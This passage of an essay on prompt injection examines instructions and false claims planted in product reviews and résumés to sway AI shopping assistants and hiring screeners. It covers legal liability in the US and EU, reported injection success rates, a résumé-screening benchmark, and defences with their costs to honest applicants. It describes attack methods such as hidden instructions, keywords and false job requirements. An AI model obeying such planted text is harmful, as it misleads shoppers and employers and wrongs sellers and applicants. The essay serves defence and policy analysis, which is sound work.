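US operators may have a defence regardless of fault. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), a provider of an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so the target of a defamatory review normally can't sue the website that hosts it. A company loses this protection for anything it helped to create or develop.

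If a shop's AI assistant quotes a planted review claiming that a kettle's handle melts, and attributes it to a customer, section 230 very probably protects the shop. The shop has a much weaker case if the assistant tells shoppers in its own words that the kettle is unsafe and doesn't mention the review, because the system has written a new sentence and removed the information that would have let shoppers judge the claim. A summary such as "some buyers report melting handles" falls between these two cases.

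The more exactly a system repeats what the attacker dictated, the more easily its operator can argue that all the information came from someone else. When a system adds its own false evidence, as Bing Chat did about *The New York Times* in 2023, the operator can't make that argument about the additions.

No federal appeals court seems to have decided whether section 230 covers text that an AI system generates. The court in the Walters case didn't rely on section 230. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not protect AI output that goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content. Diversion and omission raise a different problem, since courts have often treated ranking other people's content as protected. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok*, holding that TikTok's recommendations were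 its own speech. Even without the immunity, a seller has no claim unless a law entitled him to appear in the answer.

### German courts

German courts have gone further. In a ruling reported in June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google is contesting the decision. In September 2025, a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from letting its chatbot Grok repeat a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

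In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. On that view, an operator can't rely on the EU rule that shields hosts from liability for other people's content until they learn it is illegal.

A German court can also order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that the company was careless, although damages normally require fault. This helps a target of planted text, because the operator's best defence, that someone tricked it, does not prevent such an order. The kettle maker could get the accusation removed without knowing who planted it, but would find it much harder to get compensation for the sales it had already lost.

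### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an express duty to resist planted text. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the systems' safeguards must cover inputs designed to make the model err. Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk. An applicant has permission to submit a résumé but not to set the ranking, so an instruction planted in the résumé fits Article 15's description of an unauthorised attempt to change outputs fairly well.

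The duty falls on the provider, which is normally the vendor. Employers have separate duties, such as keeping the system's logs and arranging human oversight. These rules were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postpone them to December 2, 2027.

Article 15 doesn't protect the kettle maker, because ordinary AI search and shopping assistants aren't on the high-risk list. The Act also gives victims no right to damages, though it lets regulators fine a vendor. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to sue, but withdrew it in 2025. A national court might still use a breach of Article 15 as evidence that the vendor was careless.

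### Automated decisions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and gives individuals rights they can enforce themselves. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human review and contest the result.

Employers may argue that a recruiter makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. By that test, a ranking may be an automated decision when the recruiter reads only the shortlist.

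The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Under both this rule and American credit-reporting law, an applicant can more easily challenge a false statement about herself than another applicant's inflated score.

After hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. To avoid liability, the agency had to prove that it was not in any way responsible. The court added that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the precautions were inadequate. The same article on compensation would also govern a claim against an operator over a corrupted ranking.

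In *Russmedia* (2025), an unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for her personal data and should have checked such an advertisement before publishing it. The ruling concerns especially sensitive data, so it doesn't oblige a marketplace to check every product review. Companies normally can't use GDPR rights themselves, because the regulation protects individuals.

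### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases they can presume the defect or the causal link.

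The directive also settles the dispute about outside attackers in the victim's favour. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced even if a third party helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting a security weakness.

But most targets can't use it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability, and damage to reputation isn't on the list. Companies can't claim under it either. If planted text makes an assistant recommend a dangerous kettle that burns a shopper, the shopper might have a claim, but the maker of the safe kettle she would otherwise have bought would not.

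### A rejected applicant

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, an AI system ranks them, and the employer interviews the top five. Text planted in one applicant's résumé lifts him from seventh place to first, so a woman who would have been fifth comes sixth and receives a standard rejection.

In the United States, a rejected applicant has no general right to know why she was rejected. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and Colorado and California will have their own disclosure rules from January 1, 2027. Epstein Becker Green describes these as duties to give notice and information, and none of them would obviously reveal to her that another applicant's résumé contained injected text. She is unlikely to suspect it unless the employer finds the text and discloses it, or an employee talks about it.

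Even if she finds out, she has few grounds to sue. An American employer may reject an applicant for almost any nondiscriminatory reason, even a bad one. A negligence claim faces the rule that generally bars recovery for purely financial loss. Credit-reporting law might help if the Eightfold applicants win their case and the report about her contained an error.

In the EU, she can ask the employer for her personal data free of charge, even if she doesn't suspect anyone. The employer normally has a month to answer, and if the decision was automated, it must also explain the logic behind the decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. It held that the woman was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a company can't refuse to give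 one simply by calling everything a trade secret.

She would probably learn her score or rank, but not why another applicant did better. Data protection law protects that applicant too, and in *Meister* (2012) the same court held that a rejected applicant had no right to be told whether the employer had hired someone else. Her most useful step is therefore to contest the decision at once and ask a person to reconsider it, because a review would do little for her once someone else has the job. If the recruiter rereads the applications and finds the hidden text, she may get her interview.

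Suing for compensation means proving what would have happened without the text, in either place. An expert could run the same system on the same résumés many times, with the planted text and without it. If *p* is her chance of reaching the shortlist without the text and *q* her chance with it, and the text never helps her, the probability that it cost her the interview is

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

If a candidate makes the shortlist in 80 percent of runs without the injected text and 30 percent with it, the probability that the text caused her rejection is about 71 percent. That would satisfy an American civil court, which requires only that causation be more likely than not. German courts generally require greater certainty.

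Even so, she has proved only that she lost an interview, and with it about a one-in-five chance of the job. French courts can award the value of a lost chance, which would be 4,000 euros here if the job was worth 20,000 euros more to her than her alternatives. German courts and most American courts are less willing to do so in a case like this. She could also claim for proven distress under the GDPR, but awards for distress alone are often small.

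The test also works only if the employer kept the résumés and the vendor still has the same version of the model. US federal rules generally require private employers to keep applications for a year. Many German employers delete them after about six months, partly to comply with data protection law.

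## Safeguards that protect people outside the system

A third party targeted by planted text can't install or adjust a safeguard, and usually can't find out whether one exists. Developers also design most safeguards to protect the user. A measure that stops an agent from leaking its user's email may not stop it from sending a kettle maker's customers to a competitor.

### How well current models resist

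The strongest models now resist nearly all planted instructions in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, covers two sets of attacks. OpenAI produced one with an AI system trained to attack and took the other from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reports similar progress from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

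| Test | Newer model | Its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own attacks, average success rate | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% |
| Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% |
| 129 scenarios in a web browser | Claude Opus 5: 0% | Not reported |

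The two companies may have used different attacks and settings in the Gray Swan tests, so these figures don't show whose model is safer. Newer models have also appeared since, including the two announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Results for a single model can vary widely with the task. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, all failed. But VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1 percent. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. So even a seller who knows which model a shop uses can't tell from one published figure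 how well it would resist a planted review.

These tests also measure harms that mostly fall on the user. OpenAI lists the harmful actions in the Gray Swan tests as data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. The table does not show how often a model would follow an instruction to call a rival's kettle unsafe. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text should usually ignore that one too, but the training should not be expected to make it ignore a false claim that contains no instruction.

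### A low rate over a million readings

If planted text worked 0.21 percent of the time, as it did in OpenAI's own tests, AI assistants that read such text a million times would give 2,100 corrupted answers. This figure only illustrates the scale of the problem, because such rates measure success in a company's test environments, not the probability of harm in real use. TechRepublic makes this point about an earlier model in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

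The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among targets. A rate of 0.21 percent, or about one in 476, could mean that every planted text works on one reading in 476, so each target loses very few customers. It could also mean that one text in 476 works on every reading and the others never work. Most targets would then lose nothing, but one would be disparaged to every shopper whose assistant reads that text.

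The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that failures cluster. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of succeeding, the success rate would have passed 90 percent after 12 attempts, but it was still below 80 percent after 200. Apparently, almost every attack failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded easily in others. A shop can also cause failures to cluster by showing every shopper the same generated summary of a kettle's reviews, because a single failure then reaches all of them.

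### A defence that rejects honest applicants

Operators can add their own defences, but these can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, from December 2025, measured both the protection and the harm with a résumé-screening benchmark. The benchmark tested 150 pairs drawn from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. Models rated each applicant as a strong match, a potential match or no match, and an attack succeeded if planted text raised the rating. The planted text contained an instruction, keywords, invented experience or false statements about the job's requirements.

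On GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, each of the four kinds of text succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. With more reasoning, the average success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from about 95 percent at the lowest setting to about 21 percent at a high one. Other models resisted some kinds of text much better than others. On GPT-4o-mini, false statements about the requirements succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, while keywords succeeded 6.6 percent of the time.

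Planted text raised the ratings of some plainly unsuitable applicants. Three people with hiring experience rated 61 pairs, and all three agreed that 19 of the applicants were not a match. The models rejected about 95 percent of these applicants without planted text, but gave 42 percent of them a better rating when it was added.

The researchers then tried two defences. The first was a line in the operator's instructions telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. For the second, which they call FIDS, they inserted an unrelated instruction into each of 10,000 general conversations and trained a model on them to point out text that didn't belong. The averages in the second column are calculated from their results.

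| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average | False statements about the job that succeeded | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 32.1% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Training (FIDS) | 26.8% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The warning cut attacks by 10.1 percentage points and raised wrongful rejections by 12.5. Training did better on both counts, cutting attacks by 15.4 points and raising wrongful rejections by 10.4. Using both defences cut attacks by 26.3 points but raised wrongful rejections by 19.4, which amounts to rejecting about two in five of the honest applicants the model would otherwise have accepted.

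This is a very bad tradeoff when few people cheat. About one in 1,400 of the hireEZ résumés contained a planted instruction. At that rate, the warning would turn away roughly 1,500 honest applicants for every planted instruction it stopped. Including hidden keywords, which are much more common, still leaves a ratio of around 150 to one.

The real ratio could be much better, because the defence results seem to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, and a stronger model should make fewer mistakes. Also, if an employer always interviews the top five applicants, a screener that is equally harsh to everyone does not change anyone's rank. Honest applicants lose interviews when the employer uses a fixed standard, or when the model suspects some of them more than others.

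Calling a rejection "wrongful" also means only that the model had accepted the applicant before the researchers added the defence, and that first decision may have been wrong. The three human raters agreed on whether an applicant was a match in only 25 of the 61 cases. Without any attack, one model accepted 80 percent of a set of applicants and another accepted 20 percent of the same set. But the applicants who lost their acceptance hadn't planted any instructions, so an employer that installs such a defence should measure how many honest people it rejects as well as how many attacks it stops. OpenAI says its training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but its published results on prompt injection don't include how often the model wrongly treats an honest document as suspect.

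### Keeping one party's text out of another's file

Operators can also assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and restrict what the model can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger a harmful action. The researchers argue from how each design works, so there are no attack rates to compare.

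Some of these designs protect the user much better than the target. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. If it has planned to read the user's calendar and email the schedule to her boss, text planted in the calendar can't make it email anybody else, though it can change what the email says. Similarly, if a shopping agent plans to compare kettles and buy the best one, this design would stop planted text from adding a second purchase, which helps protect the user's money. But the text could still change which kettle the agent considers best, so the design doesn't protect the seller who loses the sale.

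A design that handles each document separately protects sellers better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a product recommender that reads customer reviews. In the simplest version, one model reads all the reviews together, so someone can use a review of one toaster to instruct the model to recommend another. A second version makes the model cite reviews for every advantage and drawback. The shopper can then check why the model praised a product, but the citations may not show why it left another out, so attempts to discredit a competitor can go unnoticed.

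In the third version, a model reads each review alone and can report only on fixed categories, such as price and ease of use. Ordinary software can then add up the reports and pick the best products. A review of one kettle no longer directly affects how any other kettle is rated, because the model reads it separately from the others and can't pass an instruction on.

An attacker can still post his review on the rival's page, where it counts as one bad review. If the rival's kettle has 120 reviews, one more hardly changes the result. If it has four, the new one makes up a fifth of the total, so the design protects established sellers better than new ones. Fixed categories also lose information. If none covers melting handles, an honest warning about one disappears too.

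The same separation works in hiring. A model reads each résumé alone and either scores it or fills in a form with details such as years of experience, and software does the ranking. Text in one résumé then cannot make the model belittle the other applicants, as the text in the supermarket cashier's résumé did in Wirth's experiment. But as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, the text can still improve its own author's rating. This can push the last applicant on the shortlist off it.

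Having the model fill in a form protects an honest applicant better than having it give each candidate a score. If planted text makes the model enter ten years of data science for a cashier, a recruiter can compare that entry with the cashier's résumé, but a score of 4.9 out of 5 gives the recruiter nothing to check. The form should also defeat false statements about the job's requirements, as long as software applies the real requirements and the model only extracts facts. Those statements were the most successful attack in the benchmark, and the warning barely affected them. However, the form may have no place for some strengths of an applicant with an unusual career.

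### What the machine read and what the person saw

Separation doesn't remove the planted text, but operators can often find and remove it from documents like résumés. People usually hide such text from human readers, so an operator can compare what its software extracts from a file with what appears on the page, as one of the hireEZ detectors did. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* recommends removing anything a reader couldn't see, converting the rest to plain text, and keeping both the original and the cleaned copy.

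Employers have to remove the hidden parts of a résumé before converting it to plain text. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed planted text more often in plain text than in structured pages, so converting a résumé with its hidden parts intact could make an employer's screener easier to manipulate.

Removing hidden text from résumés protects other applicants without requiring anyone to decide who added it deliberately. An applicant who didn't know his template contained hidden text is still judged on his visible qualifications, and the text doesn't push other applicants down the ranking. The method doesn't work against instructions planted in visible text, such as a product review.

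Many operators rely on a person to catch what the software misses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Even an alert reviewer is unlikely to spot an attack if she sees only the AI system's summary or shortlist. She needs the original documents, including some from applicants the system rejected.

In a strict ranking, applicants who lost a place on the shortlist because someone else planted text to promote himself are usually just below the cutoff. A recruiter who reads the few applications there along with the shortlist will see most of them, which might take half an hour. This won't help an applicant whom the planted text disparaged, because he may have fallen to the bottom.

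### Telling the target

An operator's response to planted text can do as much harm as the text itself. The benchmark's warning included an instruction to reject suspected cheats outright, and at least one cautious model avoided a brand because of planted text praising it. It would be safer for the software to discard the planted text and assess the rest, and for a person to hear from the accused before deciding on any penalty.

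Discarding the text doesn't repair decisions the system has already made. To repair them, the operator needs records of what the system read, which model version it used and what it produced. If a shop finds an instruction in a kettle review, it can look up every answer that drew on the review and rerun those questions without it. An employer can rerun a ranking in the same way to see who would have made the shortlist.

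Someone still has to tell the target about the manipulation, since he can't appeal against something he doesn't know happened. The new US disclosure laws on AI in hiring don't clearly require this, but an employer that discovers a manipulated ranking could write to the displaced applicant while the job is still open and offer her the interview. A shop whose AI assistant was manipulated into making claims about a kettle could tell the kettle's maker what the assistant said and for how long.

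Operators have a reason not to send such letters, because each one is evidence for a lawsuit. A law requiring them could make matters worse by rewarding operators that never look for planted text. Lawmakers could also require regular checks, or limit the liability of an operator that finds an attack itself and promptly remedies the harm. Neither seems to have been tried for planted text, so it is hard to say how operators would respond.

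An appeal helps a target most when it is quick and the person deciding it reads the original material. When a maker reports a false answer, someone needs to examine the page it came from. But a complaint shouldn't remove that page automatically, or companies would use complaints to remove honest criticism, much as the T-shirt sellers used copyright notices to remove competitors' pages. The accused also needs a real chance to deny the charge, which suspended Amazon sellers didn't always have.

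### Reviews from confirmed buyers

A marketplace can also make planting text more expensive by accepting reviews only from people who bought the product. The comparison of TripAdvisor with Expedia suggests that this discourages fake reviews, although some firms sell reviews that carry a verified label.

In the earlier example of two kettle sellers, sabotage brought the attacker $50 on average and cost him $25, including the risk of a penalty. If he has to buy a $40 kettle before he can review it, his cost rises to $65 and the attack no longer pays. If he can return the kettle for a refund, it pays again. The marketplace could ignore reviews from people who returned the product, but that would also discard honest complaints, since buyers whose kettle leaked are especially likely to return it.

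The rule also excludes honest customers who bought their kettle elsewhere, which hurts small makers that sell mostly through their own websites. A marketplace could reduce that loss by showing shoppers every review while letting its AI assistant read only those from confirmed buyers. Planted text in the other reviews would then not affect the marketplace's assistant, but a shopper's personal agent could still read it on the page.
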